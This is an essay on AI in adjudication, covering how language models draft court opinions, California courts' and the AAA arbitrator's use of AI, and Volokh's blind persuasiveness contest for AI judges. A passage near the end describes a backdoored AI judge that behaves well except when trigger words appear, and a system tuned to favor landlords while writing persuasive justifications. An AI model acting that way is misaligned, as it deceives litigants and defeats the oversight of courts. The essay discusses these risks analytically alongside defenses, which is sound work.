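# Reasons, Review and Responsibility When AI Decides Legal Cases

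## Why courts give reasons, and how AI came to write them

Judges in most legal systems explain their rulings in an opinion, a text that states the result and the reasons for it. Until a few years ago a person wrote every opinion, but judges and their staffs now have software that can produce one in minutes. Some courts use it to draft rulings, and one large arbitration body uses it to propose who should win. Whether a machine-written opinion is good enough depends on what opinions are for.

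Suppose a tenant moves out after several years and the landlord keeps the whole $1,500 deposit, counting $1,100 for repainting and $400 for a broken door. The tenant sues. In a reasoned ruling, the court first states the facts it finds, which are that the paint had faded and the tenant's dog broke the door. It then states the rule, which in most American states lets a landlord deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear. Next, it applies the rule to the facts and concludes that faded paint after several years is ordinary wear, while a door broken by a dog is damage. Finally, it gives the result, which is that the landlord keeps $400 and pays back $1,100.

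Any of these parts can be wrong. The dog may have belonged to a neighbor, or the judge may have relied on a repealed statute. Because the court has written out its steps, a reader can find the mistake.

### What the reasons are for

The landlord is the first person who needs the reasons. He learns from them that he lost the $1,100 because fading counts as wear, not because the judge thought his invoice was fake. He can then decide whether an appeal is worth the money and what to do about the next tenant.

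Appeal courts also need reasons. Appeal judges usually work from the record and the lower court's opinion rather than hearing the witnesses again. An order to pay $1,100, with no reasons attached, gives them little to check. This is one reason Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires United States federal judges who try a civil case without a jury to state their findings of fact and conclusions of law separately.

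Writing also disciplines the person who decides. Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write," meaning they had chosen a result but found they could not explain it. Some then change the result. This check depends on wrong results being hard to explain in writing, so it weakens when writing becomes easy. A language model will usually produce a fluent opinion on the paint for whichever side it is told to favor, landlord or tenant.

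Finally, reasons guide people who were not involved in the case. If the opinion is a precedent, other landlords know they cannot bill for faded paint.

An opinion need not do all of this. California's appeal courts must give written reasons when they decide a case, but they leave most of their opinions unpublished, and lawyers generally may not cite those in later cases. The losing party can learn from an unpublished opinion why they lost, but it is of almost no use to anyone else.

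Many decisions come without reasons. A jury that returns a general verdict announces who won and the sum awarded, and nobody may require the jurors to explain. Federal appeal courts affirm some judgments in a single line. The US Supreme Court turns away thousands of petitions a year, nearly all without explanation. Even the deposit case would probably end up in a small claims court, where the parties often get little more than a form with a sum on it.

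So a ruling without reasons can still be a ruling. But in each of these cases, something else partly makes up for the missing reasons. The judge instructs the jury on the law in open court and can set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. A one-line affirmance normally upholds a decision that a lower court has already explained. In California, a defendant who loses in small claims court can have the whole case heard again. Anyone who defends machine rulings by pointing to silent juries needs to explain what would make up for missing reasons when a machine decides.

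### How a language model produces an opinion

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, is to follow. Developers first adjust the program's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of writing. They then tune it to give the kinds of answers they want. Lawyers tend to forget this second step. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, objected to judges treating a chatbot as a reference work on how Americans use words, because doing so ignores how companies train and tune these systems.

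Suppose a court attorney wants a draft in the deposit case. She writes a prompt containing instructions, the two sides' papers and perhaps the statute. Many legal products also search a database and add the cases they find to the prompt. Choosing the cases is itself difficult because the law changes with each new ruling. Ho told The Verge that how the systems handle such changes is unclear and undocumented.

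From the prompt the model computes a score for every token that could come first. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. A standard formula for the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting known as temperature. Say the draft has reached the words "Judgment for the", and only two continuations are in play: "tenant" with a score of 2 and "landlord" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5 they are about 88% and 12%. The software then draws at random according to those odds, which is what engineers mean by sampling. (The scores are invented, and with clear facts the gap would be far wider.) Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, a comparison of AI in the courts of Brazil,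 China and the United States, draw the obvious consequence: the same prompt can yield different text on different occasions.

The order of writing also matters, because each token depends on the text before it. If the draft opens with the result, as many opinions do, the model produces reasons to fit that result. If the prompt asks for the analysis first, the model computes the result partly from that analysis. The model generates citations the same way it generates any other text, so it can produce a case name and number that look right but belong to no case.

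Many current models generate intermediate reasoning text before they answer. In this working draft, the model may list the issues, or try an argument and drop it. The model uses the draft along with the prompt to generate everything that follows, so the draft can change the answer. Some developers show users only a summary of it, so the judge who reads the finished opinion may never see the draft itself.

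*Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), by the Scottish law firm Brodies, draws a sweeping conclusion from a similar account. It deals with adjudication, the fast interim procedure for British construction disputes, where some standard contracts oblige the adjudicator to give reasons. The firm argues that because a language model only predicts probable words, there is no thought process behind the text to examine, and courts may refuse to accept the text as reasons at all. They may, but the sentence "faded paint after several years is ordinary wear" supports the tenant's claim equally well whoever or whatever produced it, and a court would have to explain why its origin should count against it.

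### Research and drafting

When people report that a court "uses AI", they can mean different things. The software may find or summarize material for a judge who then decides and writes (in the deposit case, "find me the statute on deposits"). It may write some or all of the opinion after a human has chosen the result ("the tenant wins on the paint, write it up"), which makes the ruling AI-drafted. Or it may choose the result ("who should win?"), which makes the ruling AI-rendered, whether or not a human signs it.

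Courts now commonly use AI for research and summary. Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow, reviewed the use of AI in courts and found that courts use it for both administrative and judicial tasks, mostly out of public view. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, the California appellate lawyer Jeffrey Ehrlich (2026) points out that Westlaw, the legal research service, markets a tool that analyzes both sides' briefs, and that Westlaw tells lawyers judges can see the same analysis. In *Judges On AI*, the federal judge Alan Albright has examined how AI could organize a court's materials before hearings and while opinions are being drafted.

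California has gone furthest in making this official. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025) proposed a rule of court and an advisory standard on generative AI, both effective September 2025. Most of the state's 58 trial courts have since decided to allow generative AI in their work, according to Law360's *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026).

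Using AI even just for research can damage a ruling. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an Oklahoma judge who used ChatGPT for research and issued an order that cited two nonexistent cases. It also describes how the Fifth Circuit removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case in October 2026 after an AI-assisted order full of fabrications. By the end of November, another federal judge, William Matthewman, was advising colleagues in *Judges On AI* (2026) on how to vet their staff's use of these tools.

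People other than judges were drafting opinions long before AI did. Ehrlich traces the practice to Justice Horace Gray, who hired the Supreme Court's first law clerk and paid him out of his own pocket. Congress began to fund clerks for the justices in 1886, and clerks spread through the lower federal courts as caseloads rose sharply between the 1960s and the 1980s. Their work expanded from stenography to research and then to drafting. Ehrlich's best example is an appeal court in Riverside, California, which sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal before oral argument. He has heard its judges discuss "what the tentative says" as though its author were somewhere else, probably because a staff attorney had written it. He argues that for judges used to working this way, a draft from a machine is a small change.

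The point about habits is fair, but it gives less reason to think the machine's draft will get the scrutiny it needs. Ehrlich himself recognizes that a court too busy to write its own tentative ruling is probably too busy to check one carefully.

Two of California's largest courts are now taking that step. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County began testing a tool that writes research memos and draft orders, and that Riverside County is testing it too. The tool is made by a company named Learned Hand and runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when the Los Angeles public radio station LAist carried the story. HSJ Chronicle's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that Riverside's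 contract is for $10,000 and that the tool also helps with tentative rulings. Both courts use the tool mainly in civil and probate matters, but their contracts and emails show that officials have discussed or authorized tests in criminal and family cases, and people will not necessarily know when the tool is used in their cases.

Courts elsewhere face heavier caseloads. Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and Ferrari and colleagues calculate that the average judge there closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. Brazilian courts build their own generative AI systems, such as Assis at the state court of Rio de Janeiro, under national rules that ban some uses and require safeguards for others. In China, courts use software to find similar cases and draft judgments, and some regions offer what the article calls "robojudges".

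Drafting an opinion is harder to separate from deciding the case than the definitions suggest. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues use "simulated judgments" to mean that a model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control of the decision and responsibility for it. But a judge who asks a model for a draft without saying who should win is also asking it to pick the winner, and whether she keeps control depends on what she does with the draft.

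### When the software proposes the result

The clearest case comes from private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute, and courts will enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest provider of such services, launched an "AI Arbitrator" on November 3, 2025. Its launch notice, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the system to construction disputes between two parties who both opt in and argue only in writing. The AAA has since opened it to commercial disputes that meet the same conditions. It trained the system on its own past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026).

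Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), each side files its argument and evidence. The software summarizes the claims, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then analyzes the key issues, and a human arbitrator, whom it picks from the association's roster, reviews the analysis and comments on it. The software also drafts an award "with brief reasoning", and the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

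Whether AI only drafts the outcome or effectively decides it depends on how carefully the human arbitrator reviews the draft. On its *AI Arbitrator* web page, the American Arbitration Association says that a human always decides and that the tool makes no case decisions on its own. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to have the software "make a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews and finalizes. Both descriptions can be true if the arbitrator works through the file and would have rejected a bad draft, but only the second is true if the arbitrator skims a coherent draft and signs it. Brodies says the arbitrator has access to everything the software had, and still warns that reviewers tend to accept a draft's framing of the dispute, or even its conclusion. The most useful figure would be how often arbitrators reverse the proposed result.

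The AAA's AI arbitrator may have decided few cases. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a May report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, noted that the service had issued no awards as of March, partly because both sides must agree to use it. That makes the advertised savings hard to interpret. The AAA's web page says cases are resolved 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less than usual. It calls these figures "early results", but the May report already repeated much the same numbers. The AAA has also said that the time to resolve a case can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That is a cut of 40 to 50%, about twice the reduction claimed on the web page.

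In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on its own submissions. The software chooses the winner, but the decision is not binding. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, would go much further and accept an AI as the judge once experts who do not know who wrote the opinions find the AI's at least as persuasive as those of average human judges. In the UK, by contrast, Brodies had seen no formal adoption of AI in deciding disputes as of late October 2026.

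Parties in an AAA case never see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. After they get the signed award, they can ask the arbitrator to fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. If they saw the draft first, they might catch mistakes that a hurried arbitrator would miss, but Brodies fears that they would argue the whole case twice and lose the savings. The Riverside appeal court shows parties its draft in every appeal despite that drawback. Ehrlich, who argues there, welcomes this because an error is far easier to deal with before the court files its final opinion than after.

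## What separates a justification from a rationalization

If the parties see a draft, they can catch errors in its reasoning, but they cannot tell whether the reasoning had anything to do with the result. A judge who studied the law on faded paint and concluded that the tenant should win could write exactly the same opinion as a judge who took a liking to the tenant and looked up the law afterward. The second judge's opinion is a rationalization, a set of reasons composed for a result she reached on other grounds.

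### Reaching a decision and defending it

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom borrowed the distinction between discovery and justification from the philosophy of science. He imagined a scientist who picks the formula for a vaccine by drawing slips of paper from a hat. The draw has no bearing on whether the vaccine works, which only testing can settle. Likewise, a judge's hunch belongs to what Wasserstrom called the process of discovery, and the argument she then gives for the result belongs to the process of justification. He thought critics should ask whether that argument is good, not where the hunch came from. German legal theorists draw a similar line between producing a judgment (*Herstellung*) and presenting it (*Darstellung*).

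The vaccine comparison is limited because whether patients fall ill doesn't depend on what the scientist writes, while no similar test can show that faded paint was ordinary wear. There is little to check a ruling against except the argument and the procedure behind it, so it is less obvious in law that how the result was reached can be ignored.

### Two identical opinions

Suppose Judge Adams and Judge Baker each decide the deposit case. Adams studies the photographs and the precedents and concludes that the tenant should get the $1,100 back. Baker tosses a coin, intending to write an opinion for whichever side wins the toss. The tenant wins, and by chance Baker's opinion matches Adams's word for word. Has Baker justified her ruling?

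On what might be called the text view, Baker has justified her decision, because an opinion justifies a result if its facts are true, its law is correct and the result follows from them. The landlord can check every step without guessing what the judge was thinking. This view works well in clear cases. If the coin had landed tails, Baker would have had to misstate the facts or the law to give the landlord the $1,100, and a careful reader could have caught her. But if the case were close, with walls both faded and scuffed after only two years, a good lawyer could write a sound opinion for either side. Baker's opinion would then pass whichever way the coin fell, and the landlord would have no ground for complaint under the text view.

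On the causal view, the stated reasons must also have produced the result, so Adams has justified her ruling and Baker has not. The landlord benefits from this requirement because his evidence could change Adams's ruling. If the photographs had shown crayon all over the walls, she would have ruled for him on the paint, while Baker's coin would still have landed heads.

Judges can also fall somewhere between the two. Suppose Baker would have abandoned the coin's choice if she could not write an opinion supporting it. Her reasons could then have stopped the wrong party from winning, even though they did not pick the winner. Anyone who holds the causal view has to say how much influence is enough. They also face a problem of proof, because only Baker knows about the coin, and a judge swayed by sympathy may not even realize it. Schauer (2009) points out in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that skeptics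 about legal reasoning think judges often fail to see how much policy preferences matter in their work, and generally do not accuse them of lying.

The causal view also raises a problem for AI-drafted rulings. A judge might rule for the tenant because she thinks the landlord's photographs show a different apartment, but tell a language model only that the tenant wins. If the model then writes that fading is ordinary wear, the opinion gives a different reason from the one that led to her decision.

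On a third approach, the commitment view, an opinion justifies a result if its author will apply its reasons in like cases and answer people who challenge them. The view builds on Frederick Schauer's article *Giving Reasons* (1995), which observes that a reason is more general than the result it supports. "The tenant wins because fading after several years is ordinary wear" covers every tenant with faded walls. A judge who gives that reason commits herself to ruling the same way for the next such tenant, including one she dislikes, unless she finds good grounds for an exception. She must also answer the landlord's lawyer if he asks why sun damage should count as wear when smoke damage does not.

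On this view, Adams and Baker may not differ on the day they sign their opinions, but they do a month later, when another landlord sues over faded walls. If Baker follows her own opinion, the coin decided only the first case and her reasons decide the rest. She never meant what she wrote if she flips the coin again. This is a sensible way to judge Baker, but it does little for the first landlord, who still lost $1,100 because of a coin flip.

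A language model is poorly suited to making this kind of commitment. It has no record of the last tenant's case unless someone puts the earlier ruling into its prompt, and its developer may replace it before the next case arrives. A court can make the commitment instead by adopting the model's opinion, following it in later cases and having a judge answer challenges to it. This may be worth the trouble because, as Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo suggest in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge*, the answer to some questions may matter less than how and why someone reached it and whom the public can hold to account.

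### Whether a machine can follow a rule

One objection to AI judges concerns who writes the justification more than what it says. It comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A vending machine that returns the right change behaves in accordance with the rules of subtraction, but it does not return the change because subtraction requires it, and it cannot recognize a wrong coin as a mistake.

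Wittgenstein also noticed that any finite stretch of behavior fits many rules. A pupil who writes 2, 4, 6, 8 seems to be adding two. He might reach 1,000, continue with 1,004 and 1,008, and insist that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers cannot show that he is wrong, since they fit his rule as well as ours. On one influential reading, his continuation is a mistake because it departs from a shared practice in which people teach the rule, use it and correct each other.

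Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine that surgeons operating on the injured Chief Justice of the United States discover that he is a machine. He had believed he was human, earned his law degree at Harvard and taken part in landmark decisions. They allow that such a machine might perform all of a judge's duties. But they doubt that it could follow rules, because it never had the childhood and social history through which people learn what rules mean, and because it could not treat a rule as something one ought to obey. They also doubt that it could justify a ruling, since they regard justification as a moral act that requires membership in the community the judge serves.

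The robot example is difficult for their own side, because the robot shared a good deal of practice with lawyers over decades of arguing with them and being corrected by them. A language model has only the written record of such practice, so the point about history applies more strongly to the model than to the robot. Judge Baker's case shows a different difficulty, which is that a judge who is able to follow rules may still not have followed one. She had a childhood, belongs to the community and swore an oath, but she did not follow the rule on wear when she picked the winner.

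Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, replies that it does not matter whether an AI judge follows rules at some deep level, so long as its opinions persuade readers who expect them to be consistent with the rules. He imagines Judge Hal, which engineers give the rules of law and instructions for applying them, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens each one against the binding precedents. Volokh would choose Robby if expert readers found its opinions more persuasive, even though it does nothing that looks like following a rule. He would choose Hal only if its opinions turned out to be more consistent with the law. He also treats the judicial oath as a means to fair and sound results.

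This is a good answer to the vending machine example, since a customer who always gets the right change has little to complain about. But in both of Volokh's designs the law helps determine who wins, since even Robby checks its opinions against precedent. A machine that picked winners at random and then wrote excellent opinions would be harder for him to defend. Its errors would show over many clear cases but might go unnoticed in close ones.

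### Whether the reasons can come apart from the decision

Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argued in 2026 that a court's decision and its reasons cannot be fully separated. A judge may not adopt a result that she cannot justify in the way the law requires. Since she will have to defend the result with legal arguments, she must decide by legal standards from the start. Reasons that a judge attaches to a result reached in some other way are a pretense. Paar concludes that whoever decides the case must also be the one who justifies the decision.

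Paar then argues that current AI cannot make legal decisions. Judges find facts, weigh evidence and apply the law. Where the law leaves them a choice, they must make it themselves and not simply copy what earlier judges did. Paar argues that AI lacks the understanding each of these tasks requires. A system that has not made a legal decision has nothing to justify, so its text is not a judicial opinion, however closely it resembles one.

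The argument here depends mostly on the claim about understanding. Paar grants that if an AI could find the facts and apply the law, it would be feasible to turn those steps into an opinion. So the link between decision and reasons does not by itself rule out AI judges, and it gives readers who think machines can make legal decisions no reason to change their minds.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without claiming that machines lack understanding. The syntax monster is an imaginary creature that studies patterns of characters in existing texts and uses them to predict, without error, the exact words a human judge would write. People give it the judge's job, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The order contains good legal reasons, but the monster issued it because certain characters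 tend to follow certain others. That may explain the order, but it does not justify taking Tom's money. Nobody would mind if the monster forecast the stock market this way, because people want only accuracy from a forecast. They also expect a judge to decide for the right kind of reasons.

On this argument, any foreseeable AI judge would be in the monster's position because it would decide by some kind of statistical correlation. That would be true even if the machine were conscious, never made a mistake or had workings that engineers could read. Attaching a good opinion to the ruling, as Volokh proposes, would not help either. A bystander could write a sound defense of a ruling that someone had based on astrology, but the ruling would still be based on astrology. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that in many cases the law does not fix one right answer in advance, so a result is right partly because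 a defensible procedure produced it. This is a problem for the text view, which could not help the landlord in those same cases.

Still, the monster is a much better judge than Baker's coin. If there is crayon on the walls, the monster rules for the landlord, because a human judge would have done so. It responds to every fact that would sway a good judge. The landlord therefore gets a ruling that his evidence could change, which he did not get from Baker. But the monster does not act on the evidence for the right kind of reason, and it is hard to say what the landlord loses as a result.

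One objection to the case against AI judges is that a human judge's reasoning depends on neurons, which have no understanding of leases. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, not to its statistical processing, and that conscious reasoning does not reduce to the brain activity beneath it, whereas an algorithm does reduce to its circuits. The case against AI judges depends heavily on this contrast. If Adams can truly be moved by the thought that fading is ordinary wear, even though her reasoning depends on neurons, a critic will ask why a machine could never be moved by a reason in a similar way. Experiments can partly settle whether the reasons a particular model states affect its answers.

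### Whether judges must mean what they write

David Shapiro argued in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) that the other limits on judges depend on their honesty. A statute does little to restrain a judge who feels free to write things about it that she does not believe. Shapiro was concerned with statements that judges know to be untrue, so a judge who misreads her own motives is not dishonest in his sense. Micah Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) distinguished sincerity, which means asserting only what one believes, from candor, which also calls for openness about one's thinking. He based the duty of sincerity on the idea that courts owe a public justification to the people they coerce.

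By this standard, Baker might be sincere in nearly every line of her opinion. She may well believe that fading is ordinary wear. She misleads the landlord only if she says or implies that this belief led her to the result, as "we therefore conclude" usually suggests.

Volokh wants an AI judge to give reasons that support its ruling, not to explain why it reached that ruling. He thinks human judges are in much the same position, since people often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness over another (the evidence on this needs separate treatment). He accepts that some insincerity is wrong and would condemn a judge who ruled a certain way to get reelected. An AI judge has no career to advance, and he thinks it can be neither sincere nor insincere because it has no real views to report.

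In his own design, however, the AI would write the most persuasive argument it could for each side and then choose the result with the better argument. The reasons would come first and decide the case, which is closer to Adams than to Baker, provided that the more persuasive argument is also the sounder one.

But a machine without motives can still serve someone else's motives. Suppose a company tunes its system to favor landlords and has it write learned opinions that justify the rulings by citing scuff marks. The software isn't lying, but the tenant is no better off than with a judge who takes bribes. Shapiro's and Schwartzman's demands then apply to the people who build the system and the judge who signs its opinions. The judge could state that a model drafted the reasons and that she has checked and adopted them. If she signed that statement without checking the reasons, she would be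 insincere in the ordinary way.

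## How the persuasive-opinion test works

Volokh avoids the question of sincerity by testing the opinions rather than their author. In "Chief Justice Robots" he imagines software that could beat human lawyers in brief-writing contests. Writing in 2019, he allowed that such software might never exist. If it does, he argues, courts should in principle accept judges built on the same technology, provided that engineers can protect them from hackers. His argument has four principles: judge the output and not the method, compare it with what humans produce, use persuasion as the measure, and promote the system from drafting opinions to deciding cases.

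### The output and the average judge

Volokh argues that people should use a program that diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, whether or not they call it intelligent. He would treat judging the same way, but he expects the program's output to include reasons. A program that only announced that the tenant gets $1,100 back would not qualify. People sometimes accept a ruling without reasons because they trust the judge's character, but a program has no character to trust.

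In Volokh's view, an AI judge's output has to match that of the average judge it would replace. He calls the contest that would show whether it does the Modified John Henry Test, after the American folk song about a railroad worker who raced a steam drill, beat it and died. Volokh considers the victory practically pointless because the railroad could not hire a whole crew of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat the ordinary worker.

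The average depends on who is in the pool. Volokh would compare a candidate for the Supreme Court with experienced appellate judges, since they are the usual candidates for the job. The comparison is harder to set up for the lowest courts, because small claims judges seldom write opinions and the organizers would have to ask them for some. Volokh sees this difficulty with juries. He concludes that the contest cannot compare jurors' opinions with a machine's because jurors give no reasons.

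### A round of the contest

Volokh suggests, as an example, ten human contestants, ten tasks and ten evaluators. In a round for judges, the organizers might pick ten cases and give the same papers to ten sitting judges and to the program. Each of the eleven would write an opinion in every case. The organizers would then remove the names and give all 110 opinions to ten retired judges, who would record whether each one persuaded them that the result is right. Each contestant could therefore score between 0 and 100.

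In an invented round, the ten human judges score 81, 76, 74, 70, 68, 66, 63, 60, 55 and 47, for an average of 66. The program scores 69, so it passes, even though four of the judges did better.

Volokh leaves the panel's voting rule open and says it should depend on how cautious people want to be. If six of the ten retired judges found the program at least as persuasive as the average human, it would pass under a simple majority rule but fail under a two-thirds rule.

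Ten cases are probably too few. Even if the 100 verdicts on the program were independent, luck alone would typically shift its score by four or five points, which is more than its lead over the average. A score of 69 can also describe very different programs. One might persuade about seven evaluators in every case. Another might persuade nearly everyone in seven cases and nobody in the other three, perhaps because it misread the statute each time. Volokh notices the same problem with court interpreters and would ideally weight their mistakes by seriousness, which would make sense for judges too.

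Researchers have run a roughly similar blind contest on a different task. *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a draft by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko and others. Sixteen contracts professors answered questions that students might ask during office hours, then compared anonymous pairs of answers, some from colleagues and some from two Google systems. The AI answers beat the professors' about 75% of the time. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder learning, compared with 12.1% of the human ones. The rate of flagged answers for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so an average professor was much easier to beat than a good one.

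Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) tested short answers for students, not judicial opinions, and draws its conclusions about legal education. The professors who scored the answers had to pick one even if they found both unconvincing, whereas Volokh's evaluators have to agree with an opinion before it counts as persuasive.

### Why persuasion and not correctness

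Volokh counts an opinion as persuasive only if the evaluator ends up agreeing with the result, including any judgment calls it required. The opinion does not have to change her mind, since she may have leaned that way from the start. Lawyers often use "persuasive" more loosely, to mean only that an argument is well made.

Volokh prefers to measure persuasiveness because scoring correctness would require an answer key. Experts disagree about the right answer in many cases, and a single expert may think several answers are defensible, as she might if the tenant's walls were both faded and scuffed after only two years. She can still say whether an opinion persuaded her, by her own idea of correctness. Volokh adds that lawsuits already work this way, since the side that persuades the judge wins even if nobody can prove the judge right.

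The measure is also flexible. It works for clear rules and for vague standards such as "reasonable". Organizers who want merciful sentences can ask the evaluators which ones seem properly merciful.

A persuasive writer can talk people into a bad result, a risk Volokh acknowledges by quoting Cicero's warning about eloquence without wisdom. His safeguard is to have retired judges evaluate the opinions. They have spent decades listening to people whose job was to persuade them, and he expects them to discard improper appeals to emotion. He asks what more anyone could reasonably want from an opinion that still convinces them.

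This reply depends heavily on the evaluators, who, as Volokh admits, have biases and blind spots. He answers that somebody has to choose judges, human or not, and that without an objective measure the best anyone can do is pick evaluators they trust. Different panels may well pick different winners. For example, evaluators who read statutes strictly by their text may favor a different program than those who look to a statute's purpose. Volokh accepts this, and suggests that elected politicians could serve as the evaluators for a Supreme Court seat.

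### How the program picks a result

Before it can issue an opinion, an AI judge has to decide who wins. Volokh turns his design, in which the program argues for every plausible result and adopts the one it can defend most persuasively, into a formula. Let R be the set of possible results, M(r) the most persuasive opinion for a result r, and P(o) the persuasiveness of an opinion o to a particular group of readers. The program chooses

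r* = arg max P(M(r)), over all r in R

where "arg max" means the r that makes P(M(r)) largest. It then issues M(r*) as its opinion.

In the deposit case, the program might consider three results for the $1,100: the tenant gets it all back, the landlord keeps it all, or they split it. Suppose it rates the best opinion for each at 0.80, 0.30 and 0.55 (these ratings are invented too). It rules for the tenant. For the scuffed walls, the ratings might be 0.56, 0.55 and 0.50. The program would still rule for the tenant, and might write just as confident an opinion, because the rule ignores the gaps between the ratings. A court could require the program to disclose the ratings, so the landlord could see how close he came. If two results tied for first, Volokh's formula would allow either, so the program would need a tiebreaker.

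Volokh thinks that software able to write persuasive briefs could, with only slightly more work, compare two of them. But the program would have only its own estimate of how readers will react, and the best opinion it can write for a result may not be the best one possible. If it wrote better for landlords than for tenants, it would rule for landlords too often. It might also give too much weight to the side with the better lawyer, a risk that bears on *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) and other experiments on persuasion.

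### Why facts need a separate test

An opinion can be entirely convincing about whose dog broke the door and still be wrong. Evaluators who see only the opinion cannot detect the error, so Volokh judges fact-finding by accuracy instead of persuasiveness.

In this version, the program and several experienced judges receive recordings of testimony, along with documents and summaries of forensic evidence. Some witnesses lie, some tell the truth and some are mistaken. The organizers know what happened, perhaps because conclusive evidence emerged later or because they withheld some evidence. In the deposit case, that evidence might be a hallway video of the neighbor's dog. The program passes if it finds the truth at least as often as the human judges do. Volokh would also like it to explain its findings, mainly so that the public will believe them, since the test can show accuracy without an explanation.

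He admits that these cases are not typical, because in many real disputes it never becomes clear who was lying. But if the program matches human judges where organizers can check the answers, he sees no reason to trust it less than the judges in other cases. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is an extrapolation. A program might be good at spotting lies that later evidence exposes but bad at spotting lies that nobody ever uncovers. Human judges could have the same weakness, and the contest would not reveal it in either.

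### From drafter to judge

Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually, starting with courtroom interpreters and brief-writing software, which businesses would pay for because it saves them legal fees. Courts could then adapt the brief-writing software into an AI staff attorney. At first it would write up whatever result the judge had chosen, and later it would also propose the result. In the last step, which he calls the AI Promotion, the program makes the decision itself.

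Volokh compares this to a law firm. The partners check a junior lawyer's briefs one at a time until they trust her work. Then they make her a partner and largely stop checking, so one overall evaluation replaces many small ones. For the program, he would want evidence that judges almost never need to revise its drafts and that it passes the blind contest. A low revision rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges who sign drafts without reading them don't revise them either. The contest is better protected against this problem because the evaluators' whole job is to read the opinions.

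A court could also keep the program as an adviser permanently. Volokh's main reason for going further is that a judge who can overrule the program can also bring her own prejudices back into the case, such as favoritism toward a lawyer who donated to her election campaign. He would keep human review wherever the drafts still had important weaknesses.

Volokh thinks that Article III of the US Constitution, which governs the federal courts, assumes human judges, so making a program a judge in them would require an amendment. He would try arbitration first, because the parties can consent to it. A consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results, then both endorse an AI arbitrator that reached those results. But one legal scholar told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether courts could enforce an award under the Federal Arbitration Act if no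 human signed off on it. The American Arbitration Association has not taken Volokh's last step, since a human still signs every award its system drafts.

### What the contest leaves out

Volokh designed the contest to give no information about how the program produced its opinions. He defends that choice in his replies to critics who think judges must follow rules and mean what they write.

The test does not measure consistency either, because each contestant writes only one opinion per case. A program that would rule for the tenant in seven out of ten runs of the same case, and for the landlord in the other three, might submit a good opinion for the tenant, and the evaluators would never see the others. Volokh expects AI judges to make discretionary decisions more consistently than juries do, but he proposes no test of this.

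He comes close when he discusses prejudice, where he would give the program the same case twice, changing only something like a witness's race or sex, and ask it to explain any difference in the result. But a program's answers may also differ when nothing in the case has changed, so a difference between two runs doesn't show that prejudice was the cause. The tester would have to run both versions many times and check whether the results differ more between versions than within each one.

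Volokh takes tampering much more seriously and discusses it at length. A hacker or a dishonest designer could make the program behave perfectly except when certain words appear in a case, and ten test cases would be unlikely to contain those words. Litigants might also discover by accident that some irrelevant phrase sways the program. A corrupted program could affect more cases than a bribed judge, because it might decide every case in a state.

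Volokh considers several defenses and sees problems with some of them. Inspectors could audit the code, as casino regulators do with slot machines, but people cannot easily read what machine learning produces. Courts could publish the program so that anyone can look for bias, but a litigant could then try thousands of versions of an argument on it and file the one that works best. For factual questions, courts could have several independently designed programs vote. Volokh also hopes that armies, which will face the same problem, will find solutions that courts can borrow. He tentatively thinks these dangers should not rule out AI judges altogether.

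Volokh concedes that the contest is of limited use for evaluating appellate judges who develop the law. These judges often have to predict how a new rule will work, and evaluators can find a prediction convincing without knowing whether it will come true. He still thinks the contest is the best measure available, and he suggests replacing AI judges about every three years and rerunning it on the newest versions. By then, some of the old program's predictions would have come true or failed, and the organizers could add those results to the score.

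## Whether persuading experts shows that a ruling is right

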